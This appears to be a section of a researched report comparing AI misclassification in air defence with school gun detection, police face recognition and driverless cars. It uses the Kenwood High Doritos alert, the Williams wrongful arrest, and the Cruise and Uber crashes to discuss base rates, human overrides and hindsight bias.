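Schools use AI to detect guns on camera, police use it to recognise faces, and driverless cars use it to identify people and objects. A wrong label can lead to an arrest at gunpoint or a fatal crash. But the targets, deadlines and opponents differ from those in air defence, so the lessons may not apply. This section uses these three cases to test whether they do.

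### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert software, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had a bag of Doritos. According to the lawsuit the boys filed in November 2026, police then handcuffed and searched all four, several officers with guns drawn. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, an officer said "It's the Omnilert" after finding no weapon.

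People caught the mistake before anyone called the local precinct. Omnilert's monitoring staff saw the alert first and passed it on, according to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). It went out at 7:04 p.m. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed the images and cancelled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

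Maryland's inspector general for education looked into how the principal had missed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video on a phone and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that a user who did this could overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

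The human override was correct and took two minutes, which is quick compared with the military cases. It failed because it did not reach everyone acting on the alert. When many people receive the first alarm, an override requires getting the correction to all of them, in addition to noticing, knowing, concluding and acting in time. Ten people in the police department had received the alert, so the precinct had a chance to learn that it was void.

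People also treated the report as more certain as they passed it on. Software had flagged a possible gun in an image, and 19 minutes later officers were looking for a person with a weapon. The crew of USS Vincennes similarly grew more certain of the label "F-14".

The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because the software analyzes moving objects and not a person's race. Allen and his three friends are Black, and Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white boys. The inspector general's reasoning does not rule out bias, because software that never receives a person's race could still make more mistakes about objects in darker hands. Only a count of false alerts by group would show whether it does.

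### How many alarms are false?

The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false. Matthews explains that the inspector general's figures are slightly different. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police.

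If both figures cover the same period, 10,000 flags would produce 400 alerts and fewer than four calls to the police. The rate of police calls only approximates the software's precision, because some alerts involved replica weapons, and a police officer's own pistol would be a correct detection that needs no call. According to the complaint, the software put the probability of a gun at 90% in Allen's case. If its scores were calibrated, nine out of ten alerts with that score would involve a gun, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless nearly all the other flags had far lower scores.

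Other detectors have similar trouble with rare targets. New York's police tested weapons scanners at 20 subway stations in 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, or 4.29%. The scanners also found 12 knives, according to City Limits, so about 9% of the alarms were for weapons, none of them guns. At a 4.29% false positive rate, a station that scanned 10,000 passengers a day would have 429 false alarms daily.

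Precision is higher where the target is more common. San Jose, California, tried a system that listens for gunshots in several parts of the city. Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) reports that the system sent police 123 alerts in its first four months, of which 50% were confirmed gunfire and 34% were confirmed false. The other 16% were unresolved, so precision was between 50% and 66%.

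Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania recently switched off a trial system that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for concealed weapons, because it kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and that the superintendent said the system was nowhere near that. But even 95% would have been far too low. If 2,000 unarmed students arrive each morning, a system that is right about 95% of them raises 100 false alarms.

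Some false alarms are easier to forgive because a person watching the same cameras might have raised them too. In another district, a different company's system flagged a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre sword and a colour guard's rifle, according to Education Week (2025).

Schools also have to worry about missed guns. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old girl. A lawsuit alleges that Omnilert's software was running and did not detect the handgun before the shooting. No court has ruled on that claim. Other misses may go uncounted because the student carries the gun all day and never fires it.

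### Police face recognition

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, for a watch theft he had not committed. Software had matched a poor image from a shop's security video to an old driving-licence photo of him. A security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft, then picked his photo from a set of six. The police held him for about 30 hours.

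The set of photos was not the independent check it appeared to be. The software searches a huge collection for faces that resemble the thief's, so anyone who compares the same image with the result is likely to see a resemblance. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of ten million photos will produce about ten wrong matches and at most one right person. A witness who chooses one of the wrong matches adds almost no evidence, just as a second Patriot battery adds little if interference affects both radars.

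Facial recognition software is very accurate on good photos. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2018 that the best programs failed to find the right person in only about 0.2% of searches. In 2019 it found that many programs were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two Asian or two African American faces as two white ones, although some of the most accurate showed much smaller differences. Neither result is a good guide to how the software performs on blurred stills from a shop's ceiling camera.

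Human checking is less reliable than people might expect. In 2015, the psychologist David White and colleagues tested people on lists of possible face matches from passport software. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better, so training can help with this task.

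Most face recognition alerts can be correct even when few of the people scanned are wanted, if the false-alarm rate is very low. London's Metropolitan Police, which scans crowds for people on a watchlist, reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. If each arrest followed a correct alert, about 99% of the alerts were right. But eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, and nobody knows how many wanted people the system missed.

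Time pressure cannot explain the Williams case, because 15 months passed between the theft and the arrest. Detroit settled with him in 2024 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result or on a photo line-up derived directly from one. The second rule matters more, because such a line-up looks like a second source of evidence but depends on the first.

### Driverless cars

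On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over, so the taxi moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

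The taxi stopped, which is often described as the safe default that a missile battery lacks, but then switched to another action that is usually safe. Choosing between the two required the software to identify what the taxi had hit.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software disregarded her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Discarding a track's history whenever its label changes is dangerous, as is never removing a hostile label.

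Uber's engineers had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. Even a safe default can do harm when most alarms are false. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such failures, was looking at a phone. The board attributed this partly to complacency about automation, which Uber had done too little to prevent.

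In October 2024 the regulator began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. It wanted to know whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond properly to it. USS Gettysburg's crew had the same kind of problem because they did not know that their IFF was failing.

### How similar are these uses to air defence?

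| | Air defence | Guns in schools | Police face recognition | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How rare is the target? | Nine missiles to 41,000 friendly flights in 2003 | Very rare: fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts in Baltimore County needed police | At most one right person among millions of photos | People and cars are common, but an imminent crash is rare |
| Is anyone trying to deceive? | Yes, often with great effort | Some people hide guns | Some suspects cover their faces | Rarely |
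| Time to decide | Seconds to minutes | Minutes, or seconds if someone is about to shoot | Days or months in an investigation, seconds in a street scan | A few seconds at most |
| Is there a safe default? | No, since holding fire may let a missile through | Partly: staff can look again, but delay is dangerous if the gun is real | Yes: make no arrest without other evidence | Usually braking, though it can cause a crash |
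| How quickly do errors come to light? | A shootdown within hours, a wrongly ignored track perhaps never | A false alarm within minutes, a hidden gun perhaps never | Sometimes only after an arrest, and a miss perhaps never | A crash at once, a near miss only if someone checks the recordings |

School gun detection is the civilian use closest to air defence, because the target is very rare, there is little time, and either mistake can do serious harm. The two differ most in the options available. Larry Lewis's "tactical patience" would have carried little risk at Kenwood, where an officer could have looked at the footage again from a distance before approaching. Waiting would be much more dangerous if someone had started shooting.

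Face recognition differs most from air defence because investigators can usually wait. Police have time to look for evidence that did not come from the image, which makes a wrongful arrest simpler to prevent and harder to excuse.

Deliberate deception matters less in all three civilian uses. A student can hide a gun in a bag and doesn't need an adversarial pattern. Tests show that physical attacks on road signs can work on some cars, but glare, fog and unusual behaviour are more common dangers. Civilian error rates are therefore more likely than wartime ones to stay roughly stable from month to month.

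### Do inquiries study the wrong cases?

Inquiries begin with a disaster and work backwards, so they rarely look at the days when everything went well. Suppose a crew skips a check on half of all days, and two accidents happen, both on days when the crew skipped it. An inquiry will report that the crew had skipped the check before every accident. But even if the check made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance (½ × ½) of both accidents falling on those days.

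The Baltimore County case has the same weakness. The schools received thousands of alerts in two years, and nearly all ended without armed officers confronting a child. The AI Incident Database lists one other false alert in the district, at Parkville High School, where staff moved students in response. A process that fails this rarely may be better than the Kenwood story suggests, though minor failures would seldom reach the news.

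Successes alone are also not enough to judge a detector. Police Magazine's *ZeroEyes Marks Successful 2025 Highlighted by Rapid Growth, Expanded Partnerships* (2026), a press release from another gun-detection company, announces more than 1,000 confirmed detections of real firearms. Readers can't calculate precision or the hit rate from that figure without the number of false alarms and missed guns. Baltimore County's schools and police told a councillor about cases in which Omnilert had helped to prevent harm, but the public statement gives no details.

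Selection bias is a serious problem for claims that a habit causes accidents, such as Snook's account of practical drift, because testing them requires a comparison with uneventful days. It matters much less for a fault anyone can reproduce. If enlarging an image on a phone hides a cancellation, one test can reveal it, however many earlier alerts went well. The inspector general's review is also more useful than most military inquiries because it includes a count of two years of alerts along with the one that went wrong.

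Hindsight creates a different bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to judge as if they didn't know. Readers of an inquiry also know the outcome. The cancellation at 7:06 stands out to them in a printed timeline, but the principal was looking at an enlarged picture of a boy's hand.

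The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence recorded beforehand. The pre-war tests that found Patriot misclassifying tracks meet this standard, as does the American ban on flights over Iran, issued hours before the loss of Flight 752. Even so, a fair assessment requires knowing how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster. Hawley's 1992 paper looks prophetic partly because nobody collects papers predicting disasters that never happened.

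### Do old systems have anything to teach about learned ones?

In 2003 Patriot used criteria that engineers had written by hand, whereas current image classifiers learn from examples. The RAF's board of inquiry could identify the criteria the Tornado had met, call them too broad and say how to narrow them. That is harder to do for a neural network. Omnilert's spokesperson said that lighting on the crisp packet, among other problems with the image, had made it look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Both are interpretations of the image made after the event, and a developer who retrains the software based on the wrong one may not fix the fault.

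Learned systems have advantages too. They can pick up distinctions that nobody knows how to write down, and a developer can retrain them when a new object appears. But like the old hand-written rules, they can fail on cases their developers did not prepare for. The rules were written to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and they failed when the battery met a friendly jet on its way home. In a report that Brookings cites, the researcher Arthur Holland Michel warns that war produces more varied data than any sample developers can use to build and check a learned system.

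*Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal, argues that learned systems are more dangerous because every copy of a model has the same flaw, whereas the 2003 Patriot failure was confined to one battery. Copies of a model do share flaws, but the contrast is doubtful because Patriot batteries also shared software and criteria, and false tracks appeared on screens in several places. The article's main example, an AI that nearly causes an attack on an allied convoy, is invented, so it illustrates the worry but is not evidence for it.

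Its practical advice is stronger. It recommends that commanders decide in advance who may switch off a faulty model and what people will do without it. Hempfield's school could easily switch off its detector because it still had a walk-through scanner, but a missile battery under attack may have no backup.

Hawley argues that better technology has not made the old experience obsolete, because the weak point was the person's job. Designers automate a task because a machine should do it better, then leave a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. In the 2017 report that Brookings quotes, he wrote that "Humans are very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of such work. The argument applies whether the machine uses written rules or a neural network. The Uber driver in Tempe was supervising a modern learned system and failed in much the way he describes.

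But his argument applies only while a person has to supervise. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to become complacent, so its safety depends on the software and on any staff who help remotely.

### Which lessons depend on the technology?

What fools a classifier depends heavily on the technology. The Tornado's descent matched a written rule in Patriot, a printed pattern exploits a particular network, and a misleading sign works only on a model that can read. A school or car company should not assume that its system has Patriot's weaknesses, or that it has no others.

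The effect of rare targets does not depend on the technology. A better classifier can lower the false-alarm rate, as the London figures suggest, but the share of alerts that are false will still depend on how rare the targets are. Checks that share a source are likewise weaker than independent ones, whatever the software.

Lessons about people fall between these. A new model will not remove boredom, expectation or deference, but their effects vary with training and design, as the difference between ordinary passport officers and expert examiners shows. The failure at Kenwood did not depend on unusual psychology and would be among the easiest to fix. The inspector general recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same format, and that the safety office review how many people receive them. The students go further. They are asking the court to bar the county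 from using such software until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*.
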